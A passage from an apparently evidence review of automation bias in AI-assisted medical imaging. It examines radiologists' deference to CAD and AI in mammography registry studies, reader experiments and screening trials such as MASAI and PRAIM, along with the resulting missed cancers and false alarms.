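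Evidence from daily work shows that clinicians' deference to AI changes over time, but it can't establish how much deference is too much. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 389 radiologists in one American hospital system as it introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. The researchers say their data fit either explanation.

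Over the whole period, the radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. The researchers cite a typical sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86% for such systems. If 15% of the scanned patients had a clot, 98% of a typical system's negative results would be correct, and radiologists would agree with nearly all of them even without looking at the AI. Only 53% of its positive results would be correct, well below the 84% that the radiologists accepted. Either this system was much more specific than the typical one, or the radiologists accepted many false alarms. This calculation depends heavily on the assumed 15%, so the accepted positives would need to be checked to know whether many were false.

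### Whether experience protects

In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists were 37 percentage points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. For inexperienced radiologists, the gap was 60 points. The very experienced group had only five radiologists. They might also have rated the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions better than less experienced radiologists even without AI, in which case the smaller gap would partly reflect skill at reading mammograms rather than resistance to wrong advice.

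*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compares readings of the same scans with and without the AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans, some of which carried a false mark. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The drop was smaller in the more experienced groups, a clear pattern for a study with only 30 readings per group.

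*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports a similar result for people reading X-rays. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 among students. When it was right, accuracy rose by about 13 points both overall and among students. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a paper on medical education, also cites evidence that trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI output more often.

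In larger studies, experience seemed to matter less. Yu and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists using AI on chest X-rays and found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit from it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no clear relationship between experience and how often radiologists agreed with the clot detector, although some radiologists rejected half of its positive results and others rejected almost none. In Povyakalo's reanalysis of the early mammography trial, the most able readers appeared to be harmed the most by computer-aided detection.

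Part of the disagreement may come from the kind of error. The aneurysm study tested false alarms, and the clearest difference between groups in Dratsch's experiment was in how far they followed suggestions that were too high. People learn to recognise harmless variants that look like disease by seeing many of them. Experience may help much less when the AI wrongly labels an image normal, because the clinician must then find the disease without being shown where to look. Bernstein's radiologists, who had between 1 and 14 years of experience, missed many more cancers when given a false "normal" label, but there were too few radiologists to compare by seniority. It is therefore reasonable to expect senior readers to dismiss more false alarms than junior ones, but there is little basis for expecting them to catch what the AI misses.

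### From planted errors to expected harm

A planted-error experiment measures how much worse clinicians do when the AI is wrong. To estimate the harm in practice, that excess has to be multiplied by how often the deployed system is actually wrong:

extra misses per 100 cancers = (miss rate with wrong advice − unaided miss rate) × cancers the AI misses per 100

In Bernstein's worst result, misses rose from 2.7% to 33.0%, an increase of 30.3 percentage points. Bernstein and colleagues cite an average sensitivity of 87% for AI on chest X-rays, so a typical system would miss 13 of every 100 cancers. The expected harm is 13 × 0.303, or about 4 extra missed cancers per 100 cancers. If 1% of patients have lung cancer, that is 4 in every 10,000 patients X-rayed. Applying the 30.3-point increase to all cancers, rather than only to those the AI misses, would give about 30.

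The AI correctly flags the other 87 cancers. If that raises the radiologists' detection of them by more than 4.5 percentage points, they will make up for those 4 and find more cancers overall than they did alone.

The same calculation for false alarms gives much larger numbers, because nearly all patients are cancer-free. With the 89% specificity that Bernstein and colleagues cite, the AI would wrongly flag about 1,090 of the 9,900 patients without cancer. An excess of 34.6 percentage points among them would mean about 380 unnecessary CT scans, though radiologists may also avoid some unnecessary scans in the 8,810 patients whom the AI correctly clears.

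The excess also depends on how hard the cancers are to find, but the multiplication treats it as a fixed property of clinicians. The radiologists in Bernstein's experiment found almost all of the four mislabelled cancers unaided, whereas the cancers that real software misses are often hard for people to find too. If radiologists would find only 60% of those cancers unaided, and wrong advice reduced their detections by the same proportion as in the experiment, there would be between 2 and 3 extra misses rather than 4.

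Other differences could raise the figure. The advice was wrong in 13% of Bernstein's cases, 30% of Dratsch's main set and half of those in the flawed arm of Qazi's trial. Errors this frequent give clinicians reason to become suspicious, which they may not be if they see only one a month. A more accurate system could then do as much harm as a less accurate one. If an upgrade halved the AI's misses from 13 in 100 to 6.5, but radiologists came to trust it so much that the excess doubled to 61 points, there would still be 4 extra missed cancers.

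An average error rate can also hide a group of patients for whom the AI is nearly always wrong. In Jabbour's trial, clinicians' accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when they used the biased model without explanations. If a deployed model had that kind of bias against one patient in 50, accuracy for those patients would fall by 11 points, but the hospital's average would fall by only about 0.2 points, too little to notice easily.

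## Registry studies of mammography software in routine use

Within a few years of FDA approval, enough American clinics were using CAD for researchers to look for its effects in the records of ordinary patients. These records cover far more women than any reader study, and cancer is as rare in them as in daily practice. But nobody assigned the software at random, and the records don't show which lesions it marked.

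### How registries count a miss

Most of this research uses data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a group of regional mammography registries in the United States. Each registry collects radiologists' assessments of screening mammograms, along with information about the women, such as age and time since the last mammogram. It then links these records to a state or regional cancer registry, so researchers can identify a missed cancer even if another hospital diagnoses it eight months later.

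Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, followed each woman for 12 months or until her next screening mammogram, whichever came first. They counted an examination as positive if the radiologist called a finding suspicious or asked for immediate follow-up. If the woman was then diagnosed with cancer, they classified a positive examination as a true positive and a negative one as a false negative.

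Under these rules, a recall counts as a detection even if the radiologist recalled the woman because of a false mark and the cancer was elsewhere in the breast. Software that leads to more recalls will therefore raise measured sensitivity slightly by chance. A missed cancer also counts as a correct clearance if it grows slowly enough to stay hidden until the next screen.

A bigger limitation for studying vigilance is that registries give only overall sensitivity, while applying the reliability model requires separate figures for marked and unmarked cancers. Omission errors are only one possible cause of a fall in sensitivity with CAD, and they could still occur if overall sensitivity stayed the same.

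### The 2007 study

Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the most disputed of these studies in 2007. *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) describes its main results and the reaction. The team examined 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time, all using R2 ImageChecker, and their radiologists read 31,186 mammograms with it. The researchers knew when each facility had started using the software, but not whether a radiologist had looked at the marks on a particular mammogram.

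| | Adopters before CAD | Adopters after CAD | Facilities that never used CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 89.2% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.7 | 17.6 | 14.3 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.70 |

After adopting CAD, the seven facilities recalled about 30 more healthy women per 1,000 and did 19.7% more biopsies, both statistically significant increases. The rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant because it was based on only 156 women with cancer in the CAD period, of whom the radiologists recalled 131 and missed 25. Fenton and colleagues estimated that properly measuring an effect on sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD.

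The harm this study demonstrated was more false alarms. Radiologists at these facilities seem to have recalled more women without getting better or worse at telling which of them had cancer. In the simple ROC model, just lowering their threshold for recall until specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% would have given a sensitivity of 84.4%, almost exactly the sensitivity they reached.

Detection of invasive cancer fell by 12%, from 2.98 to 2.63 per 1,000 women, which at first looks like lost vigilance. Over the same period, detection of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, rose by 34%. Fenton suggested in Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists pan study critical of computer-aided detection* (2007) that CAD might lead radiologists to find some cancers and miss others that it left unmarked. This explanation is plausible because DCIS often shows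 up as calcifications, which the software marks well.

But the study's own counts don't support it. Before CAD, the radiologists missed about 73 of 326 invasive cancers, or 22%. Afterwards they missed about 21 of 103, or 20%. They found fewer invasive cancers per 1,000 women after CAD was introduced because fewer of the women had one. With numbers this small, though, a modest rise in misses could have gone unnoticed.

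### Objections and replies

Many radiologists disliked the paper. Some of their objections were better than others.

In an editorial in the same issue, which Diagnostic Imaging quotes, Ferris Hall suggested that the study might be flawed because it did not assess how long radiologists take to adjust to CAD. Fenton replied to Ridley that the facilities had used CAD for 18 months on average and that leaving out the first three months made no substantive difference. His team had also tested whether the effects faded over time and found no evidence that they did.

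Months of use may be a poor measure of experience, though. The 38 radiologists at those facilities had read an average of only 821 mammograms each with CAD, about a month's work in a busy practice. The study is good evidence about radiologists with modest experience of the software, but it can't show what happens after they have read 10,000 mammograms with it.

Robert Nishikawa objected in Diagnostic Imaging to pooling the seven facilities that adopted CAD with the 36 others, which had different patients and radiologists. He said the radiologists using CAD were generally more experienced, while Stamatia Destounis told Ridley that they were less experienced. The study's figures support Destounis, since radiologists with under ten years of experience read 27% of the mammograms at facilities using CAD, compared with 17% at facilities that never adopted it.

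Comparing the same facilities before and after adoption avoids most of this problem, and specificity fell in that comparison too. Regression to the mean could explain some of the fall, since the adopters started with higher specificity than the other facilities, but it can't explain why their specificity ended up well below that of the others.

Nishikawa's objection is more damaging to the paper's most quoted result, because that comparison, which found an area under the ROC curve of 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it, used all 43 facilities. He thought the curve looked wrong, and the unadjusted figures partly support him. In the simple ROC model, the area for facilities that adopted CAD was 0.936 before adoption and 0.934 afterwards, and the area for facilities that never used it was 0.942. The published analysis adjusted for patients and radiologists and used the full scale of assessments,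 so its results need not match these. But the unadjusted data show little sign of a 0.048 gap, and the fall in specificity is much stronger evidence.

In a May 2007 statement, the American College of Radiology (ACR, 2007) attributed the lower accuracy to more false positives and pointed out that the radiologists had not detected fewer cancers. It also said, correctly, that the study design could not show how many cancers they would have missed without CAD. The design also could not show how many they missed because of CAD.

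Stephen Feig and Fenton also disagreed about whether finding more DCIS is good, which a year of follow-up is too short to settle. Feig told Ridley that most DCIS found on mammograms becomes invasive, and he saw the rise as a shift towards earlier detection. Fenton answered that many of these growths may develop so slowly that the woman would never have needed a diagnosis, or that ordinary screening would have caught them at an early invasive stage.

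### What a year of follow-up hides

Levman (2013) made a more technical criticism in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*. Suppose a screening centre finds 800 cancers a year, and another 200 women are diagnosed within a year of a clear mammogram. The registry puts sensitivity at 80%. Suppose radiologists also miss 100 visible cancers that grow so slowly that nobody would find them until a later screen, so the registry does not count them as missed. If CAD helps radiologists find all 100, detection rises by 12.5%, but measured sensitivity rises only from 80% to 81.8%.

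The first two rows below follow Levman's example. The last row applies the same arithmetic to software that makes radiologists miss 100 more of the slow-growing cancers.

| | Found | Missed, diagnosed within a year | Missed, found at a later screen | Measured sensitivity | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without CAD | 800 | 200 | 100 | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| CAD helps | 900 | 200 | 0 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
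| CAD harms | 700 | 200 | 200 | 77.8% | 63.6% |

Levman concludes that registry studies have underestimated CAD's benefit. Short follow-up does hide benefit, but it hides harm just as well. If reduced vigilance caused radiologists to overlook slow-growing cancers, sensitivity based on one year of follow-up would barely fall.

Levman recommends instead counting the cancers found in the first round of screening with the new software, because later rounds are less informative once some of the cancers have been removed. In the 2007 study, detection rose by only about 1%, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. That is discouraging, but some of these women were probably having their second mammogram with CAD, and the confidence interval (3.51 to 4.98) is wide enough to include a 12.5% rise.

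### A busy practice in North Carolina

The main rebuttal to Fenton came from Gromet (2008), in *Comparison of Computer-Aided Detection to Double Reading of Screening Mammograms*. Gromet's practice in Charlotte had two radiologists read each mammogram until 2003, when it switched to one radiologist with CAD. The same nine radiologists worked in both periods, so differences in skill between groups can't explain the results. They were also very practised, reading an average of 9,531 mammograms a year, and had read an average of 13,201 with CAD during the study. Yee (2008), in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, gives these results:

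| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two readers | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 |
| Both readers | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 |
| One reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 |

One reader with CAD recalled significantly fewer women than two readers without it. The difference in sensitivity between those two arrangements was not significant.

The 9-point gain over a single reader is probably too high. In the years of double reading, the second radiologist found 0.34 cancers per 1,000 that the first had missed, which lowered the first reader's measured sensitivity. In the CAD years there was no second radiologist to find such misses. If none of those cancers would otherwise have been found within a year, the first reader's measured sensitivity without a second reader would have been about 87%, and the gain from CAD about 3 points.

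Yee reports Gromet's view that performance did not suffer after the switch from two readers to one reader with CAD. The sensitivity figures are consistent with this, but the detection rate fell from 4.46 to 4.20 cancers per 1,000. If cancer was equally common in both periods, the practice left more of it undetected with CAD, and those cancers surfaced too late to be counted as misses. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Gromet's study makes a large loss of vigilance among experienced, high-volume radiologists unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one.

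### Larger numbers and older women

In *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) repeated the first analysis on 1.6 million film mammograms taken in seven states between 1998 and 2006. Of the 90 facilities, 25 had adopted CAD and used it for an average of 27.5 months. The study included 1,013 women with cancer whose radiologists had used CAD, more than six times as many as in the 2007 study.

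False alarms still increased, but by much less than in the 2007 study. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity at the adopting facilities fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, or about 5 more false recalls per 1,000 healthy women, compared with 30 in the 2007 study. *Benefit of Second "Pair of Eyes" Small*, in The Hospitalist, reports an adjusted odds ratio for sensitivity of 1.06, which was not significantly different from 1 (no difference). Because this study included more cancers, it is much better evidence than the 2007 study that CAD had little effect on sensitivity.

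Sensitivity was lower at facilities using CAD than at those that never had it, and Levman suggests that uncounted slow cancers may explain this too. They can't explain it alone, because in Levman's arithmetic finding more cancers always raises measured sensitivity at least slightly. Differences between the facilities' patients or radiologists are a more likely explanation.

In AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, Michael Linver objected that the data were old and that CAD had improved greatly since. Wendie Berg took the result as a warning and wondered whether radiologists had become complacent about subtle masses and asymmetries, which they knew CAD marked less reliably than calcifications. Such complacency would be surprising, since knowing this gives radiologists good reason to look harder for masses. The JNCI study had no record of CAD's marks, so it could not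 test her suspicion.

Fenton's third study, published in 2013, was the most favourable to CAD of his studies. It used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Fierce Healthcare's *Mammo plus CAD increases cancer detection at cost of more false positives* reports greater detection of DCIS and a 6% increase in early-stage invasive cancers. Among women without cancer, further testing rose by 19% and biopsies by 10%. Yee points out in *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study* that the outcomes were short-term, so the study can't show whether any of these women lived longer. DCIS is also less likely to harm an older woman, because she has fewer years in which it could become dangerous.

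### The same radiologists with and without CAD

By 2015, digital mammography had largely replaced film, and radiologists had used CAD for years. Lehman and colleagues analysed 625,625 digital mammograms read between 2003 and 2009, using data from five registries. Of the 271 radiologists, 82 always used CAD, 82 never did and 107 read some mammograms with it and some without.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
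|---|---|---|
| **All radiologists** | | |
| Examinations | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| **Radiologists who read both ways** | | |
| Examinations | 337,572 | 45,990 |
| Sensitivity | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 89.6% |

Across all radiologists, none of these measures differed significantly, and the study did not find the extra false alarms reported in earlier studies. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. This is a stronger response to the objection that radiologists need time to adjust than Fenton's exclusion of three months.

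Among the 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 6.3 points lower with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). If sensitivity without CAD was 89.6%, that interval corresponds to a loss of anywhere from less than half a point to 18 points. A higher threshold explains little of the difference, because in the simple ROC model, raising specificity from 89.6% to 90.7% would lower sensitivity by only about one point.

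This is the strongest sign in any registry study that CAD made radiologists miss cancers, but Lehman and colleagues urge caution about it. It comes from one of several secondary analyses, and the confidence interval only just excludes no effect. It also depends on few cancers. At the overall cancer rate, the 45,990 examinations without CAD would include roughly 230 cancers, of which the radiologists missed about 24. At the miss rate with CAD, they would have missed about 38, a difference of about 14.

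The median radiologist in this group used CAD for 93% of examinations. A radiologist who used it that often and read an average number of mammograms would have read about 250 without it, with one or two cancers among them. Most of the information about unaided reading must therefore come from the minority who often read without CAD.

Lehman and colleagues could not tell why a radiologist had used CAD for one woman and not another. If radiologists tended to use it on harder mammograms, sensitivity would be lower with CAD even if the software did no harm. Differences between sites could have the same effect, because Lehman and colleagues describe these radiologists as working at some sites with CAD and others without it.

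The two groups of women differed. Across the study, 34% of examinations without CAD were of Asian or Pacific Islander women, compared with 7% of those with it. Women whose radiologists used CAD were also more likely to have had a mammogram a year earlier (73% versus 58%). Cancers tend to be harder to detect in women screened that recently. In Fenton's 2007 data, sensitivity was 77% when the previous mammogram was 9 to 15 months old and 88% when it was 21 to 27 months old. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for race and time since the last mammogram, but these imbalances suggest that the groups may also have differed in unrecorded ways. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the study also did not record which CAD product the radiologists used.

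The size of the loss is another reason for doubt. Suppose the software left a quarter of cancers unmarked, as in the Taylor trial, and had no effect on the marked ones. To lower overall sensitivity by 6.3 points, it would have to lower sensitivity on unmarked cancers by 25 points. If it left only a tenth unmarked, it would have to lower sensitivity on those by 63 points, which may be more than radiologists' sensitivity without any aid. The experiments with early CAD found losses of only 2.3 points (Taylor) and 7.3 points (Taplin). Years of daily use may make people rely on CAD far more than they do in an experiment, but chance and differences between sites probably account for much of the gap.

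The 2-point difference among all radiologists is easier to reconcile with those experiments. With a quarter of cancers unmarked, the difference would require a loss of about 8 points on the unmarked cancers, which is close to Taplin's figure. But the 2-point difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.10).

The subgroup shows no sign of deskilling. Most of these radiologists used CAD for nearly all their work, yet as a group they found 89.6% of cancers when they read without it. The same differences between sites could have inflated that figure.

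### Why the laboratory gains did not carry over

Early research suggested a much larger benefit than this. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a retrospective study from 2000 in which radiologists missed 21% of cancers. According to the review, CAD could have prevented 77% of those misses. That would have raised sensitivity by 16 points.

The calculation assumes that radiologists act on every correct mark. If they dismiss 71% of the useful ones, as in Nishikawa's experiment, the 16 points shrink to about 5, before subtracting anything for cancers that radiologists overlook because of the software.

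In another influential study, set in a real clinic, Freer and Ulissey (2001) screened 12,860 women, and the radiologists recorded an opinion on each before looking at the CAD marks. CAD raised the number of cancers found by 19.5%, from 41 to 49, a difference of only eight. Levman considers this design more reliable than a registry because it compares two readings of the same mammogram, and it is certainly better at showing which cancers the marks helped to find. But like the experiments that showed marks after an unaided reading, it can't show whether radiologists searched less carefully at first because they expected the marks. Some of the eight may therefore be cancers they would normally have found alone. A registry compares radiologists who have CAD with radiologists who don't, so its result can include the effect of a less careful search.

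Laboratory case sets also make marks look more useful than they are in routine screening. In the 120 cases of *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software correctly marked 16 cancers but also marked the images of 73 of the 89 healthy women, so 18% of the marked cases had a mark on a cancer. With the same software and 5 cancers per 1,000 women, the share would be about 0.3%, and taking every mark seriously, which is sensible in the laboratory set, would be exhausting.

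Lehman and colleagues compared the number of extra cancers CAD finds with the number of false marks it produces. On the most optimistic view, CAD improves sensitivity by 20%, which adds about one detected cancer per 1,000 women screened. To find it, the radiologist has to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. Many of the radiologists in Fenton's 2007 study read between 1,000 and 2,000 mammograms a year. At 1,500 a year, a radiologist would see one or two marks that revealed an overlooked cancer, along with 3,000 to 6,000 false ones, and would probably pay less attention to each mark as the year went on.

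If radiologists take the false marks seriously, they recall more healthy women, as they did in 2007. If they learn to dismiss them, specificity recovers, but they may also dismiss useful marks. The results over time fit this account. Extra false recalls per 1,000 healthy women fell from about 30 in the first study to 5 in the second and none in Lehman's. However, changes in the software and the move from film to digital images could also explain the trend.

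Radiologists in a clinic may also use CAD differently from those in an experiment, where researchers set the order of reading. Fenton told Diagnostic Imaging that some favourable studies might reflect radiologists using CAD as instructed. Carl D'Orsi, a co-author of the 2007 paper, had heard of radiologists treating CAD as the first reader, and Carol Lee of the American College of Radiology said nobody knew how common misuse was. In AuntMinnie's article on the 2011 study, Bonnie Rush described radiologists who looked at the marks before the images. Registries can't separate these radiologists from those who followed the instructions. The average across both groups is arguably the more useful figure for a patient, because she can't know which kind of radiologist she will get.

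The software's ability to mark calcifications seems to have carried over from the laboratory. Lehman and colleagues found 1.19 cases of DCIS per 1,000 examinations with CAD and 0.95 without it, a significant difference of about one additional case for every 4,000 examinations. Fenton's Medicare study also found more DCIS with CAD. In Lehman's data, detection of invasive cancer was no higher with CAD (2.9 per 1,000, against 3.0 without it).

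## Clinical trials and rollouts in screening programmes

In a trial, researchers decide which examinations get CAD, so a difference in results is much easier to attribute to CAD than it was in the registry studies, where clinics bought it for their own reasons.

### One reader with early CAD against two readers

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert et al., 2008) tested whether one reader with CAD could match the usual two. The trial randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28. The main results come from the about 29,000 women whose mammograms were read both ways. The two small groups presumably kept readers from assuming that somebody else was checking every case.

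| | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 227 | 199 (87.7%) | 198 (87.2%) |
| Recall rate | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 21.1% | 18.0% |

Reading each mammogram both ways ensures that neither arrangement looks better just because its women had more cancer. The 227 cancers are apparently those that at least one arrangement found. If so, both found 170, only the two readers found 29, and only the reader with CAD found 28. Chance can affect the comparison only through the 57 cancers that just one arrangement found. On these counts, the margin of error for the ratio of the two detection rates is about 7.5% either way. It would have been nearly 30% if the researchers had split the same women into two separate groups.

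The trial was also an equivalence trial. An ordinary trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to find one. In an equivalence trial, researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check whether the data exclude a difference that large in either direction. In this trial, the data are compatible with the share of cancers found by the reader using CAD being anywhere from about 7 percentage points lower to 6 points higher.

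One reader with CAD found about as many cancers as two readers, but recalled five more women per 1,000. This is little evidence about vigilance, because no group had a single reader without CAD. If a second reader increased the number of cancers found by about 13%, as in the Dutch programme, one reader without CAD would have found about 176 of the 227 cancers, and CAD would have added about 22. But CAD could have added 22 by helping the reader find 22 cancers and causing no misses, or by helping with 40 and causing the reader to miss 18 others. Checking whether the software had marked the 29 cancers that only the two readers found would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

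### Sorting by risk score in the MASAI trial

In the Swedish MASAI trial, examinations with the AI's top score of 10 had two readers, and the rest, about 90%, had one. That makes 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a 45% cut, close to the 44% reduction in workload that the trial measured.

Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the group with ordinary double reading, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). *Augmentation or erosion?* reports recall rates of 2.2% and 2.0%, respectively, in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. In each group, 1.5% of women had a false positive.

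A higher detection rate could still accompany more missed cancers, if the AI mostly found slow-growing ones. The trial's primary outcome was therefore the interval cancer rate. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that it was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18). The trial had a non-inferiority design, which tests only whether the new arrangement is worse by more than a chosen margin. The researchers fixed this margin in advance at 20% more interval cancers, and the data exclude an increase above 18%. An 18% increase would be about one more interval cancer for every 3,200 women.

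Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as fewer missed cancers, which matches the counts, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), but these comparisons are descriptive too.

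Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference, but this may overstate the benefit. The AI group had about 74 more cancers detected at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Even if the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78.5%, because every cancer found at screening counts towards sensitivity, whether or not it would have caused symptoms before the next screen. Some of the other 60 or so extra cancers would have been found at a later screen, and finding them earlier may help those women a lot. Others might never have needed treatment. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

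The trial changed the number of readers, the score they saw, and the marks on examinations scoring 8 or more all at once, so any effect on vigilance is hard to isolate. It is good evidence that these changes together do not perform much worse than double reading. The place to look for human misses would be among the lower-scoring examinations, which a radiologist read alone with a reassuring score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* gives some idea of how many cancers receive these lower scores. The software version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version gave a 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers and did no better on interval cancers.

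Suppose 13% of the cancers that Swedish double readers normally find score below 10. That would be about 34 of the 265 cancers expected in a group this size. If the radiologists reading alone in the AI group had become so complacent that they missed half of these, 17 cancers would have been lost, but the group could still have found 74 more cancers than expected through gains elsewhere. Some of the 17 would later have appeared as interval cancers, but they would have been hard to notice among 80 or 90 others. I know of no reason to think this happened.

 

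### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

The largest study of current AI in breast screening is PRAIM, a German rollout without random assignment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could use a viewer with or without AI. An examination was placed in the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer.

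The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it provided a "safety net" alert, which appeared only if the radiologist had read the images without marks and judged them unsuspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably true of most of them, but the second radiologist might have caught some, and so might the first if they had not been expecting an alert.

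During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists used the AI viewer to read examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their ordinary software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer initially couldn't enlarge all four images together, and because annotations from different viewers did not display well at the consensus conference, where radiologists discuss suspicious cases. This put more healthy women in the AI group, where 59.4% of examinations were tagged as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

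The researchers replaced their planned analysis with a weighted one. For each examination, they estimated the chance that the radiologists would use the AI viewer, based on who the radiologists were and whether the software had tagged the examination as normal. They gave the most weight to examinations where this chance was close to 50%.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
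| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Invasive cancers, adjusted | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| DCIS, adjusted | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjusted detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). This result depends heavily on the adjustment, which more than doubled the gap between the groups. The adjustment was surely in the right direction, since the AI group had fewer suspicious examinations, but its size is less certain. Among examinations without the normal tag, 3.7% in the AI group were suspicious enough for the safety net, against 3.3% in the control group. The AI group may therefore have had slightly more cancer to find among these examinations, unless the weighting by radiologist removed the difference. When Eisemann and colleagues tested their method on a made-up intervention that should have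 had no effect, it gave a difference of only 0.8%.

More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, and the rise in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. Fewer invasive cancers of the most aggressive grade were detected with AI (0.6 per 1,000, compared with 0.8). This difference does not establish harm, because its confidence interval barely excludes zero and it is one of many subgroup results, but it is a reason to examine the interval cancers.

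### Other results in breast screening

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, hid the AI's output from the radiologists while they read. One radiologist plus AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as double reading by two radiologists (1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone detected 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Radiologists who can't see the output can't be reassured by the absence of a mark, although they may still try less hard if they know the software is running.

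The Korean AI-STREAM study is closer to American practice because a single radiologist reads each mammogram. Detection was 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.01 without, and recall did not change significantly. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, pools this study with MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD but advises against using the pooled figure because the three studies addressed different questions. This advice is sound, since adding AI to one reader, replacing a reader with it, and using it to decide how many people read an image place different demands on clinicians.

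OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a 2026 Spanish trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues in which software cleared low-risk examinations with no human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read the others. Workload fell by 64% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. Recalls rose by about 15%, too much to meet the trial's criterion for non-inferiority. Radiologists' inattention cannot affect examinations they don't read, but they also have no chance to catch a cancer that the software wrongly clears.

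*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. A lower threshold alone can't explain both changes, because it would have raised false positives. This makes the rollout one of the more encouraging, though other changes over time could have contributed.

A much larger British trial has just begun. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announces a three-year study of nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. It will test whether one specialist with AI can replace two for most images. This is essentially the question Gilbert studied, but with better software and over 20 times as many women.

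### Adenoma detection in colonoscopy trials

Colonoscopy has many more randomised trials than breast screening. The software draws a box on the live video when it detects a possible polyp, and the doctor decides whether to remove it. Seager, Sharp and colleagues (2024) ran the COLO-DETECT trial in 12 English hospitals, assigning 2,032 patients to colonoscopy with or without the GI Genius system. The Hospitalist (2025) reports that the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 56.6% with the software and 48.4% without it. Doctors found an average of 1.56 adenomas per procedure with it and 1.21 without.

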